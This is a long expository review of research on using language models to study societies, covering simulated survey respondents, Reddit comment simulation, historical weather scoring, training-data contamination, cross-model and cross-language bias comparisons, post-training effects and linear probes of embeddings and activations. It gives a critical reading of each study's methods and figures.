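The panels failed because the models tend to give the most likely answer for each simulated person. In one of the surveys, 22% of real Americans reported a visit to an emergency room. If the chance is about 22% for every type of person, "no" is the most likely answer for each of them, and a model that always gives the most likely answer will simulate 500 people who never went. This happened with two of the five models. None of the five produced a respondent who had married, had a child or been a victim of crime in the period covered. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports the same mismatch in chat models more generally, and finds that changing the temperature did not fix it. Simulating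 people one by one may therefore be a bad way to find out what a model has absorbed about a population.

Models reproduce differences between countries moderately well. Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, simulated 685 respondents from each of 30 countries and compared their answers to 42 questions with the European Social Survey. The models were small ones from 2024, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and larger models may do better. When Wang gave one of them only a person's sex, age and birth year, the typical correlation between simulated and real country averages was −0.03. Adding the country's name raised it to 0.52. The country's name alone also gave 0.52, and a full profile of 20 characteristics gave 0.44.

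So the model was ranking countries rather than adding up the views of the people in them. Its ranking wasn't impressive either. Predicting each country's answer from the average of its neighbours gave a correlation of 0.55 and about a third of the model's error (0.056 against 0.180, on a scale from 0 to 1). As Wang points out, we also can't tell from the correlation whether the model learned survey results, online talk about countries or national stereotypes.

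Some of the rankings were reversed. On whether gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish, the correlation was −0.82. A low number means agreement on that question, but the prompt gave the scale only as digits, so an auditor could mistake a confused scale for a strange view of Europe. Labelling the ends of the scale in words largely removed the reversal.

Simulated survey answers usually vary far less than real ones. In a test on Singapore's part of the World Values Survey, which asks about morality, religion and politics in many countries, *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) found that simulated answers had on average about 24% of the real standard deviation. The main exception was homosexuality, where the models kept up to 70%. The study attributes this to the models identifying homosexuality as the one live moral dispute in Singapore. If that is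 right, models pick up only the disagreements that people argue about in public.

Silicon samples do worst at predicting individuals' answers. Within countries, Wang found a typical correlation of at most 0.03 between a person's real and simulated answers, while a simple statistical model using five demographic facts reached 0.21. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (Ku, 2026) reported better results with larger models and a Taiwanese election survey. The models predicted 52% of individual answers correctly, within six points of a conventional method trained on the same population. Accuracy ranged from 67% for partisan attitudes to 23% for views on Taiwan's sovereignty. These percentages are hard to compare with Wang's correlations, because anyone who always guesses the most common answer will be right fairly often without knowing anything about individuals.

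Even a sample with perfect averages can contain people who couldn't exist. Suppose a program draws every answer separately from the real distribution. It will get each question right overall while producing respondents who pray daily and don't believe in God. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, devised a measure that catches this:

respondent coverage gap = D(human to simulated) / D(human to human)

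Each person's answers to 100 questions define a point. D is the distance within which 95% of real people have a nearest neighbor, measured once to the simulated sample and once to other real people. The gap is the first distance divided by the second, so distances of 0.25 and 0.20 give a gap of 1.25. A fresh sample of real people should score about 1.

Six language models scored between 1.20 and 1.28 on the American part of the World Values Survey, where lower is better. A program that draws each answer separately, ignoring how opinions fit together, scored 1.16. It had an unfair advantage, since the researchers fitted it to the same people they tested it on. Larger models, or prompts that included all of a person's earlier answers, sometimes closed the gap, but none matched a statistical method that also used the correlations between pairs of questions (1.04).

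*Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) found that prompts which make simulated answers agree better with individuals' answers can make the overall distribution of answers less accurate. A claim that a model "matches public opinion" therefore means little unless the author says which kind of match was measured.

### Reactions on Reddit

In *Handle with CARE*, Wen, Lim and Ma (2026) compared comments written by models with comments people had written unprompted, rather than with survey answers. They collected 9,947 comments from 207 Reddit communities on 2,166 news articles about Covid-19, all from 2020. Two versions of Google's Gemini Pro wrote a comment on each article. The model saw only the article in one condition, and the article and the community's name in another. In a third, it also saw the community's description of itself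 and had to reason about the community's values before writing. GPT-5 labelled the tone of the real and simulated comments.

Information about the community helped the models predict which communities were more negative than others and which resembled each other in tone, but it did little to help them predict reactions to a particular article. Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the attitude of the real comments in 63% of cases without the community's name, 62% with it, and 60% with the description and reasoning. For the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 59%, 63% and 62%.

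With the full description, Gemini 2.5 Pro matched how often people were sarcastic but not what they were sarcastic about. About 22% of the real comments were sarcastic, compared with 37% of the model's comments when it saw only the article and 22% when it had the full description. Over the same change, the share of the model's comments whose exact tone matched a real reaction fell from 36% to 31%.

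The gains were also uneven. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, tone improved for 71 communities between the barest and fullest prompts and got worse for 103. Wen and colleagues decline to guess why some communities got worse results, since they don't know all 207 well enough. Their benchmark also represents each community narrowly, using up to five of the most upvoted comments on each post. It therefore records what was popular there and mostly leaves out members who disagreed or never commented.

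### Five centuries of German weather

Researchers can use archives to test whether a model's errors change with the age of the material. *Who Warmed the Archives?* (Creanga and Dinu, 2026) uses German chronicles, newspapers and official weather records. Climatologists have read such documents and scored each month on the Pfister index, from −3 for very cold to +3 for very warm relative to a local historical baseline. The index is an interpretation of documents, though its designers calibrated it against thermometer readings for the period when both exist.

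The researchers asked six models to give each of the same 702 quotations from 1500 to 2000 a warmth score, then subtracted the experts' score. Before 1800, every model's scores were too cold on average. After 1800, five of the six were too warm on average in every period. Gemini 2.5 Flash's average difference from the experts went from −0.33 for the sixteenth century to +1.01 for 1900–1949, and GPT-5-mini's went from −0.53 to +0.59. The sixth model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was clearly too warm only in 1900–1949 and slightly too cold overall. The paper's subtitle, "LLMs Overestimate Historical Warmth", therefore fits most of the models after 1800 but none of them before.

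In all six models, the error rose with the year, by 0.13 to 0.34 points per century. A historian who relied on Gemini's scores would find about 1.4 points more warming between 1550 and 1950 than the experts' index shows. That is a large difference on a seven-point scale, though the year explains only 1 to 5% of the variation in the models' errors.

A correlation would not reveal the problem. On twentieth-century texts, Gemini's scores had a correlation of 0.32 with the index, the same as a simple method that weighs which words appear, but Gemini's average error was 1.72 points and the simple method's was 0.90. Training on about 4,000 scored quotations had taught the simple method how experts use the scale. Showing Gemini three similar scored quotations before each question cut its error to 1.44.

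Creanga and Dinu suspect that the models have learned that the world has warmed and apply this knowledge to old texts. To test whether the models were reacting to dates, they deleted years and phrases such as *Anno Domini* from the quotations. The trend hardly changed in the four models they retested, and they conclude that the models apply a present-day assumption largely regardless of the date.

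This doesn't quite follow. An assumption that ignored a text's age would make every century seem too warm by about the same amount. The error can grow with the year only if something in the text also varies with the year, and old spelling, such as *schney* for *Schnee* (snow), is an obvious candidate. The choice of quotations may also contribute, since those from before 1900 contain equal numbers of cold, neutral and warm months and the later ones don't, though the researchers tried to allow for this by comparing like with like. The meaning of "a hard frost" may also have changed in 500 years. A model trained only on old text would be a cleaner test, because it could not have learned about modern warming.

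### When the model has already seen the answer

All of these comparisons need a record that is independent of the model, and often there isn't one. For example, the US Census Bureau publishes its tables on the web, and if a training corpus contained the table of county incomes, a model that ranks counties correctly by income may only be reproducing that table. The correct ranking would then be evidence of memorization, and would add nothing to what the Census Bureau had already published about American society.

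A model might also have learned indirectly, from news stories about the table or from scattered traces of local life such as property adverts and complaints about a closed factory. The model would be a new source of information about the counties only if it had learned from those traces, but its match with the census could look the same in every case.

The risk that a model is simply remembering a published figure probably depends on how often people repeat that figure. The census numbers in LocalBench were public, yet the models got at most 15.5% of the numerical questions right. Models are much more likely to remember national statistics that journalists quote every year.

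Some researchers check whether a model has seen a survey's results by asking it. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* asked three models for the published results of the 2022 General Social Survey, an American survey of social attitudes, and told them to answer only if they truly recalled the figures. All three answered every time that they did not. This is weak evidence that they had not seen the results, because a model can draw on something it has seen without being able to recite it or report having seen it. The study also notes that the models may still have trained on individual respondents' answers.

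A better check is a quiz in which the model has to pick an original text out of several altered versions. *Seeing Is Locating* (2026) gave GPT-6 Luna such a quiz, with four options per question, on 200 published descriptions of places and 200 written for the study and never published. After correcting for the order of the options, the model gave the highest probability to the original in 47.2% of cases in both sets, far above the 25% expected by chance. The equal scores suggest that the model favoured the originals for their style, not because it had memorised them. Without the unpublished descriptions as a control, the study would have reported contamination that probably wasn't there. Such a quiz also detects only memory of exact wording, so a model that shows none could still give the population of every place described correctly.

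Another remedy is to use data from after the model's training. Argyle and colleagues did this with the 2020 US election, which took place after GPT-3's training data ended. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) had models infer voters' ethnicity from their names and other details. Accuracy was 84.5% for voters who had registered by 2010 and 81.8% for those who first registered in 2025, too late to be in the training data as voters. The models can't have been recalling most of these voters from their training data, or the gap would be much larger.

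New data can sometimes be predicted from old data, though. Most counties that were rich in 2015 were still rich in 2025, so a model that had memorised an old table would do well on a new one. Asking which counties had moved up or down would be a better test, because the old table doesn't contain those changes. The new data may also be included in the next model's corpus, which would make them a weaker test of that model.

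The last option is to use figures that nobody has published. Doudkin calculated from survey data how three narrow groups of Americans, each defined by four demographic characteristics, had answered questions about events in their lives. Repeating the national figures for each group gave an average error of 7 points, and Doudkin found that neither the simulated panels nor the direct question had a lower error. The test covered only three groups. Unpublished targets also don't rule out help from memory, because a model can start from national figures it learned in training and adjust them.

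## Comparing models, languages and stages of training

Checking a model's answer about Germany and Brazil against a record can show that the answer is right, but not why the model gave it. To find the cause, researchers compare models that differ in a known way. If American, French and Chinese models all answer that Germany is safer, the cause is probably something they share, such as web pages that all the developers collected. If the answer changes with the developer, the language of the question or the stage of training, that factor is more likely to be the cause.

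The four models in *Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines* mostly ranked China below its reference position. When they had to pick out uncooperative countries, all four also usually named the UK less often than the reference ranking implied. France did well with some models and worse with others. These results alone are not enough to conclude that the agreement about China and the UK comes from the web, or that the differences over France come from the developers.

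### How independent the models are

Agreement among models means little if they all learned from the same pages. Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2025), in *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?*, reviewed developers' published papers and found that early GPT, Llama and PaLM models (from OpenAI, Meta and Google) were all trained on Wikipedia, collections of books and Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Since 2023, developers have mostly stopped listing their training sources in such papers.

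Developers also train models on AI-written text deliberately, not only by accident when they collect text from the web. In distillation, they train a "student" model on the output of a "teacher". Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, trained teachers to favor the opinion-survey answers of one group of Americans, such as Democrats or Republicans. Students acquired the teacher's preference even when their training material contained no opinion questions. Two models can therefore share an opinion because one was trained on the other's output.

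In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models. Shared training may not explain all of this agreement, because some wrong options are more tempting than others, and students who had never met would probably also choose the same wrong answer more than a third of the time.

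A similar result for forecasting is weaker evidence than it seems. According to *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, possibly because of shared data, similar post-training or similar architecture. But each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and because the outcome is the same for every model, even two forecasters who always guessed 50% would have perfectly correlated errors.

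Differences between models can mislead too, since chance produces some of them. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined ten copies of a small model trained on the same data but with different random seeds, the numbers that determine things like a model's starting parameters. The copies' overall scores for stereotyping differed by at most 4 percentage points, but their scores for stereotypes about physical appearance differed by up to 19. A researcher who found a gap that large between an American model and a Chinese one might attribute it to culture when chance could have produced it.

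### An American and a Chinese system

In *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms* (January 2026), Hu, Peng and colleagues tested two common expectations about culture in language models. One is that a model reflects its developers' culture, and the other is that it switches culture with the language of the prompt, as some bilingual people do. They compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with ERNIE 4.5, from the Chinese company Baidu, and used the two companies' image generators, DALL-E 3 and iRAG-1.0, for drawing tasks. Each system did eight tasks 100 times in English and 100 times in Chinese, for 3,200 responses. Other models scored the pictures and the open-ended text.

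The tasks came from earlier psychology experiments, in which East Asians paid more attention to context and relationships than North Americans did. For example, when given a seagull, the sky and a dog, East Asians were more likely to pair the seagull with the sky, and Americans to pair it with the dog. Americans also valued excitement more, and East Asians valued calm more.

| Average score | Higher among | American system | Chinese system | English prompts | Chinese prompts |
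|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra objects drawn in a landscape | East Asians | 11.5 | 8.1 | 8.9 | 10.7 |
| Background objects in a description | East Asians | 8.7 | 12.3 | 10.9 | 10.1 |
| Blaming the individual | Americans | 4.67 | 4.75 | 4.74 | 4.68 |
| Blaming the group or situation | East Asians | 2.81 | 3.17 | 2.93 | 3.05 |
| Pairing things by relationship | East Asians | 8.1 | 6.0 | 7.0 | 7.1 |
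| Share choosing the bigger smile as ideal | Americans | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| Wanting to feel excited | Americans | 4.00 | 4.65 | 4.52 | 4.12 |
| Words for excitement in an ideal life | Americans | 0.06 | 1.88 | 1.50 | 0.44 |

The Chinese system was the more "American" one in several rows, but pictures of success followed the human pattern. DALL-E 3 produced more excited ones than iRAG-1.0 (113 against 79) and far fewer calm ones (2 against 41). Hu and colleagues list 18 human patterns, and the models matched them about as often as chance would. The contrast between the two developers matched 7, contradicted 9 and was unclear for 2. The contrast between the two languages matched 8, contradicted 7 and was unclear for 3.

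The study calls some of the contradictions "cultural reversal" because English prompts brought out behaviour that psychologists associate with East Asia. The systems mentioned more background objects in English, and ERNIE paired things by relationship more in English (6.8) than in Chinese (5.3). Other results followed the human pattern, as they should if language switches culture. Chinese prompts led to more objects in the drawings, and the averages imply that GPT-4o's pairing score was about 7.3 in English and 8.9 in Chinese. The study found no overall effect of language on pairing because the opposite effects in the two models cancelled out.

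Its other main finding is "service persona camouflage". When asked how often it would ideally like to feel calm and similar emotions, ERNIE gave the highest possible rating in all 100 English runs. Hu and colleagues infer that post-training gave the models the manner of a relentlessly positive assistant, which hides cultural differences the models had learned from text. That is plausible, but they tested no base models, so they couldn't compare answers from before and after post-training. The other three combinations of model and language showed some variation. ERNIE's ratings for excitement were also well above GPT-4o's, so the persona didn't hide every difference.

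### Whether models have a culture of their own

Hu and colleagues conclude that models have a "machine culture" rather than being imperfect mirrors of human culture. This machine culture is an unstable mixture that results from blending many cultures' text and then training the model to be helpful and safe. The term doesn't imply that models have beliefs or values.

The evidence supports the negative part of this claim better than the positive part. On these tasks, neither the developer's nationality nor the language of the prompt predicted the answers well, though the study covered only one company per country and one wording per task. This doesn't establish the positive part, because answers that two theories about human culture fail to predict may have a pattern of their own or no pattern. A shared machine culture would presumably make GPT-4o and ERNIE more like each other than like any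 human population, but the study did not test this. ERNIE's long lists of objects might just be wordiness, since it also used more words for both excitement and calm. The study also treats the mismatch between drawing and describing as incoherence within each country's models, but different models did the drawing and the describing.

A model that mirrors society imperfectly could produce the same results. If it were trained on both American and Chinese text, it would probably show a mixture of habits from each, which is roughly what Janowicz meant by distortion.

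Other researchers have found that the developer's country does matter. In *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements*, Negru, Lemnaru and colleagues (2026) asked two American models (GPT-4.1 and Llama 3) and two Chinese models (DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 2.5) whether they agreed with statements from a debating website. For instance, the American models tended to agree that employers should not be allowed to offer unpaid internships, while the Chinese models tended to disagree. The two groups of models differed in the same direction as Americans and Chinese people on all six dimensions of a well-known scheme for comparing national cultures.

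That comparison included only the statements on which the two groups of models disagreed, which exaggerates the gap. Across all the statements, Qwen fitted the Chinese profile but DeepSeek did not. DeepSeek accepted hierarchy about as little as the American models, and it was the most indulgent of the four. A match in only one of two Chinese models is weak evidence for a national pattern. *Estimating the Geopolitical Preferences of Large Language Models* (2026) found no such pattern in models' positions on United Nations resolutions. Of the five permanent members of the Security Council, the US was furthest from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet, and France was closest to DeepSeek.

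A model's country of origin may matter more for what it knows. *The performances of the Chinese and U.S. Large Language Models* (2026) found that American models did worse than Chinese ones on traditional Chinese culture, especially on fill-in-the-blank questions. The effect of language also depends on the topic. *Assessing Agentic Large Language Models in Multilingual National Bias* (2025) found that models often favoured the country whose language they were questioned in. But *Do LLMs Capture Embodied Cognition and Cultural Variation?* (2026) found that models interpreted words like "this" and "that" much the same way in Chinese and English, although speakers of the two languages differ.

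Models are still worth studying for their own sake, because many people and organisations rely on them, whether or not their behaviour matches any human culture. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers, each of which used a randomly chosen model to rank job applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of the applicants got no interviews at all. If the employers had ranked people at random and independently, the figure would have been 0.3%. Some of the models' agreement may be legitimate, because some applicants are a poor fit for the job, but an applicant would want to know about it either way. Research like this doesn't need a theory of how models reflect society, and calling the pattern a culture adds little.

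### Before and after post-training

Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, compared seven base models with their post-trained versions on a task close to the question about Germany and Brazil. They described disputes between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's military aircraft, and asked which had acted more justifiably. Eight countries took turns in both roles, and the researchers averaged over both orders of the names. They measured a preference in log-odds:

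score = log P(first country) − log P(second country)

A score of 0 means even odds, +1 means about 2.7 to 1 and +3 about 20 to 1.

Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 went from −0.15 on China before post-training to +2.91 after it, or from roughly even odds to 18 to 1 in China's favour. It was the only model that ended up clearly favouring China. All three Western models moved against China, and three of the four Chinese models moved towards it, the exception being 01.AI's Yi. Six of the seven models therefore fit a split between Western and Chinese models, which is suggestive, but a result at least that lopsided would occur by chance one time in eight.

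The title's claim that the humans, not the pretraining data, are responsible depends on the base models being neutral. But a base model that always chose the first option would score exactly zero once the researchers averaged over both orders, whatever it had learned about China. Bladon and Bent acknowledge that their question may not bring out preferences the base models have. The result for Qwen also depends on the model answering immediately. When Qwen could write a sentence or two of reasoning first, it chose China about as often as the other country, though its probabilities still leaned towards China (+0.84).

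Yahia and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion about stereotypes. They tested more than 780 saved versions of models from different points in training, using pairs of sentences such as "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" and the same sentence with "diligent" instead of "lazy". In the smallest OLMo 2, an open model with published training data, the preference for stereotypes rose fastest in the first 7% of pretraining and changed little afterwards. It was also stronger for stereotypes whose words appeared together more often in the training data. Post-training changed the preference slightly, in both directions, strengthening stereotypes about professions by 14% in OLMo 2 and weakening them by 9% in Llama 3.2, for example.

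Both studies may be right. Yahia and colleagues compared the probabilities of whole sentences, which works the same way before and after post-training. Bladon and Bent asked questions, and post-training changes how a model answers questions. A model could still treat "lazy Italians" as a likely phrase while declining to call Italians lazy when asked. If so, sentence probabilities are better than answers for studying a corpus. But the studies also covered different topics, so testing this explanation would require using both measures on the same topic and models.

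Post-training also changes how models represent a population. Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, had three base models and their post-trained versions simulate Americans answering 59 survey questions on the economy. Between 25 and 27% of the base models' answers would have to move to another option to match the real distribution, compared with 37 to 46% of the post-trained models' answers. The base models shrank differences between groups such as Democrats and Republicans to about 70% of their real size, while the post-trained models exaggerated them to roughly twice their real size.

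So a base model seems the better choice for simulating people, but its advantage is smaller than it sounds, because giving every option the same share would have an error of 27%. Post-trained models were generally better when the researchers asked directly for the distribution, as Doudkin's results would suggest.

The proportions of opinions in a model's answers don't match those in its post-training data, which makes it hard to work backwards from the answers to the data. Liu and colleagues trained models on mixtures in which, for example, 70% of the examples gave the Democrats' usual answer and 30% the Republicans'. When the models answered directly, they sided with the majority more often than the mixture did. Letting them reason first brought the proportions much closer to those in the data.

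One-sided training can also make another view hard to elicit. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained models to favour one side of a cultural value, such as individualism over collectivism. The models soon chose that side by default on nearly all new questions. With further training, they increasingly failed to answer as collectivists even when told to, mostly because they could no longer identify the collectivist answer. Training them only to recognise such answers restored much of their ability to give them. So a group's view may have been common in a model's corpus even if the post-trained model can't express it.

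### Larger models

Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models*, fitted a simple formula to predict a place's coordinates from a model's activations for its name. The formula accounted for 34% of the variation in location in the Pythia model with 14 million parameters and 75% in the one with 2.8 billion. Errors were smaller for places in countries that the corpus named more often, though the link was mild.

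Errors fell on every continent as models grew, but they became more unequal by the Gini coefficient, a measure of relative inequality that economists use for incomes. Larger models were more biased here only in this relative sense. For example, if the average error falls from 100 to 50 in Europe and from 200 to 150 in Africa, both continents improve by the same amount, but Africa's error goes from twice Europe's to three times Europe's.

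Newer studies also find that more capable models improve unevenly. In *Assessing Agentic Large Language Models in Multilingual National Bias*, GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet favoured English-speaking countries less than GPT-3.5 did, but ranked countries in a similar order. In Grief-Albert and colleagues' study, the 32-billion-parameter post-trained Olmo 3 stated public opinion with less error than the 7-billion-parameter version (19% against 29%), but simulated it with more (43% against 37%). Outside researchers can't extend the comparison to the largest commercial models, because the companies that make them don't release the base versions.

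### Separating the causes for Germany and Brazil

GPT-4o-mini has no public base version either, so Kerche and colleagues could only suspect that human ratings caused its refusals. A researcher studying why models rate Germany as safer would have to start with an open model.

A researcher could first compare a model's base and post-trained versions. For each, the researcher could compare the probabilities of "Germany is safer than Brazil" and "Brazil is safer than Germany", and do the same for a plain fact, such as which country has more people. If the base model got the population right but gave the two safety statements equal probabilities, post-training would be the likely source of the preference for Germany. If it gave equal probabilities within both pairs, the test would have failed. If it already favoured Germany on safety, pretraining was enough to produce the preference, though post-training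 might have strengthened it.

To measure the effects of pretraining and finetuning, a researcher has to vary both. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) did this in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* for 32 cognitive biases, such as choosing differently when the same odds are reworded. They finetuned two pretrained models, OLMo and T5, on each of two sets of instructions, with three random seeds per combination. The results grouped more by pretrained model than by instructions, though only loosely. But OLMo and T5 differ in architecture and size as well as corpus, so the grouping can't be attributed to the text alone.

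For Germany and Brazil, the two base models should therefore have the same design and size, with one trained mostly on English text and the other mostly on Portuguese. Suppose the log-odds in favour of Germany came out like this:

| | Post-training set 1 | Post-training set 2 |
|---|---|---|
| English corpus | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Portuguese corpus | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Changing the corpus moves the score by 1.4, and changing the post-training moves it by 0.2. If the gap between corpora were also much larger than the gaps between random seeds, the corpus would be the main cause of the difference in scores. If models given post-training set 1 instead scored 2.0 with both corpora, and models given set 2 scored 0.3 with both, post-training would be the main cause.

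Asking one model in both languages is an easier substitute, but it doesn't show which stage of training caused a difference in the answers. In Bladon and Bent's study, all seven base models became more favourable to China when the prompt was in Chinese, and the post-trained versions did not shift measurably more on average than the base models. Unless researchers also ask the base model, they can't tell whether a different answer in Portuguese comes from pretraining, post-training or both.

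Even a clear result for the corpus would not show whether Germany's lead came from crime reports or from thrillers. To find out, a researcher has to examine the training text or choose it. Some researchers have chosen it, training one model on writing from before 1930 and a matching one on modern text.

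## Reading places and populations from a model's internal vectors

Years before ChatGPT, social scientists studied static word embeddings trained on the text of a single decade. These models give each word one fixed vector (a list of numbers) based on the words that occur near it. They cannot answer questions, so researchers compared the vectors. Researchers now do something similar with the activations of language models, and sometimes find information there that is missing from the models' written answers.

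### One vector per word

The most widely used program for making embeddings, word2vec, moves through a text a few words at a time and adjusts the vectors to better predict which words occur together. Words that appear in similar surroundings end up with similar vectors, even if they never appear side by side. *The Geometry of Culture* (Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans, 2018) gives the example of "doctor" and "lawyer", which would be close together if both often appeared near "work" or "job". The vector for "nurse" moves a little towards those of feminine words each time "nurse" shares a context with "she" or "her".

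To measure whether a word is associated with wealth or poverty, a researcher subtracts the vector for "poor" from the vector for "rich". This gives an axis from poor to rich, and the researcher can place any other word on it. Real vectors have about 300 numbers, but this example uses two. If "rich" is (0.9, 0.4) and "poor" is (0.1, 1.0), the axis is (0.8, −0.6). The researcher projects a word onto the axis by multiplying the word's first number by 0.8 and its second by −0.6, then adding the results.

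| Word (invented vectors) | Vector | Projection onto the axis |
|---|---|---|
| golf | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.77 − 0.17 = 0.60 |
| camping | (0.60, 0.80) | 0.48 − 0.48 = 0 |
| boxing | (0.28, 0.96) | 0.22 − 0.58 = −0.35 (after rounding) |

In this invented corpus, golf has associations with wealth, boxing with poverty and camping with neither.

Kozlowski and colleagues built axes like this for class, gender and race. They found that words' positions on these axes closely matched the associations people reported in a survey. They then applied the method to American texts from across the twentieth century and found slow but persistent changes in how class and gender relate. In the version published in 2019, they reported that the markers of class kept changing while its basic dimensions stayed fairly stable, except that education became closely tied to affluence.

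A comparison with the census came from Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2018), in *Word embeddings quantify 100 years of gender and ethnic stereotypes*. They used an embedding trained on Google News and nine others, one for each decade from the 1910s to the 1990s. For each occupation, they calculated

gender score = distance from words for men − distance from words for women

so a positive score means that the occupation is closer to the words for women. In the Google News embedding, the scores and the share of women in each occupation in 2015 had an r² of 0.50. (A later review, *Using word embeddings to investigate cultural biases*, gives the correlation as 0.50, but that is its square. The correlation is about 0.71.)

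The match was weaker in the historical embeddings. A single line fitted to all nine decades had an r² of 0.24, and in the worst decade r² was 0.12. But the relationship was similar throughout, so a given score corresponded to roughly the same share of women in 1910 as in 1990. Between the 1950s and the 1990s, the average score moved towards women as women took up more of these jobs. In every decade, though, occupations with equal numbers of men and women were closer to the words for men.

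The embeddings seem to reflect who people think does these jobs more closely than who actually does them. Garg and colleagues had ratings from online workers of how strongly each occupation is stereotypically male or female. For the same occupations, the Google News scores matched these ratings better than they matched the census, with an r² of 0.66 against 0.45. In the study's 2017 preprint, they also put both measures into one regression, and the ratings still predicted the scores while the census shares no longer did so to a statistically significant degree. This suggests that much of the embedding's match with the census came through stereotypes, which are partly accurate.

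The raters were Americans of the 2010s, and people who were adults in 1910 can no longer be surveyed. The best historical evidence in the study comes from surveys of Princeton undergraduates in 1933, 1951 and 1969, who chose the traits they considered typical of Chinese people. Changes in their answers between 1933 and 1969 matched changes in the embeddings moderately well (r² = 0.47), but Princeton undergraduates did not represent Americans as a whole. The researchers identified ethnic groups by surname, so they had to leave out Black Americans, whose surnames overlap too much with those of white Americans.

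Other researchers have compared countries instead of decades. *Gender stereotypes embedded in natural language are stronger in more economically developed and individualistic countries* (2023) used word embeddings from Wikipedia in 82 languages and from Common Crawl in 75. It measured, for example, whether men are associated with career words over family words more strongly than women are. The paper's title states its finding, but a language is an imperfect stand-in for a country, since people in Spain, Mexico and Argentina all write for the Spanish Wikipedia.

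### How a linear probe works

A static word embedding has one vector for "Georgia", whether the text is about Atlanta or Tbilisi. A language model's activations also depend on the surrounding words. The model computes a new set at each layer, or stage of processing, so there are far more numbers to examine. Researchers usually examine them with a probe, a simple predictor trained to read one property from the activations. The formula that Godey and colleagues used to compare small and large models was a linear probe.

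Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model's activations contain the latitudes of places. The researcher collects several thousand place names with known latitudes and runs each one through the model. For each name, the researcher saves the activations at one layer, usually those for the last piece of the name, because by then the model has processed all of it. In a model with about 7 billion parameters this gives 4,096 numbers per place. The researcher then sets aside some of the places for testing and fits a formula to the rest:

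predicted latitude = b + w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w₄₀₉₆a₄₀₉₆

Here the a's are the activations, the w's are weights that are the same for every place, and b is a constant. With so many weights, the formula could fit the training places almost perfectly by exploiting coincidences. Ridge regression discourages this by penalising large weights. It chooses the weights that minimise

Σ(y − ŷ)² + λΣw²

where y is a place's true latitude, ŷ is the predicted one, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The researcher picks λ by trying different values on the training places.

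Finally, the researcher applies the formula to the places set aside, which played no part in choosing the weights, and calculates

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

where ȳ is the average true latitude. An R² of 1 means that every prediction is exactly right. An R² of 0 means that the probe does no better than giving the average for every place, and a probe that does worse than that has a negative R².

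For example, suppose three test places lie at 10, 30 and 50 degrees north, and the probe predicts 14, 30 and 42. The squared errors add up to 16 + 0 + 64 = 80. Always predicting the average, 30, would give 400 + 0 + 400 = 800. R² is therefore 1 − 80/800 = 0.9, a high score, even though the probe put the northernmost place almost 900 kilometres too far south.

### Places and dates in Llama 2

In the best-known study of this kind, *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) trained linear probes on the base versions of Meta's Llama 2 models, using six sets of names.

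| Names | Number | Property predicted | R², 7 billion parameters | R², 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 39,585 | Coordinates | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Places in the US | 29,997 | Coordinates | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | Coordinates | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | Year of death | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | Release date | 0.79 | 0.89 |
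| *New York Times* headlines | 28,389 | Publication date | 0.56 | 0.75 |

More complex probes did hardly any better than a weighted sum. Asking the model for the location before giving the name made little difference, but putting ten random words or word pieces in front of the name made the results noticeably worse.

The world map covered places unevenly, which its R² does not show. All the names came from the English Wikipedia, and Gurnee and Tegmark kept only places whose articles had at least 5,000 views over three years. English-speaking countries were therefore overrepresented, and the UK had more railway stations in the dataset than any other country. About a quarter of the names included a state or province. The researchers changed "Dallas County, Iowa" to "Iowa's Dallas County" so that the probe would not just read the activations for the word "Iowa", but "Iowa" was still in the input.

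A probe can also get a high R² when the activations contain no map. Suppose they contain only the country each place is in. The probe could learn the average position of French places from the training data and predict that position for every French town. Towns in the same country are fairly close together compared with the size of the world, so the errors would be modest. The geometry would then have come from the coordinates the researchers supplied to train the probe.

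Gurnee and Tegmark left out one country at a time, trained the probe on the rest, and used it to predict the positions of places in the missing country. They measured the error for each place as the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own prediction was. Random guessing would give an error of 0.5. For the largest model, leaving out the country raised the error from 0.07 to 0.16. The probe tended to put the missing country in the right direction from the others but in the wrong position. They call this weak evidence that the model had learned the relative positions of countries, and note that it might instead have learned which larger region each place is in. In New York, leaving out a borough raised the error from 0.26 to 0.43, which is not much better than chance.

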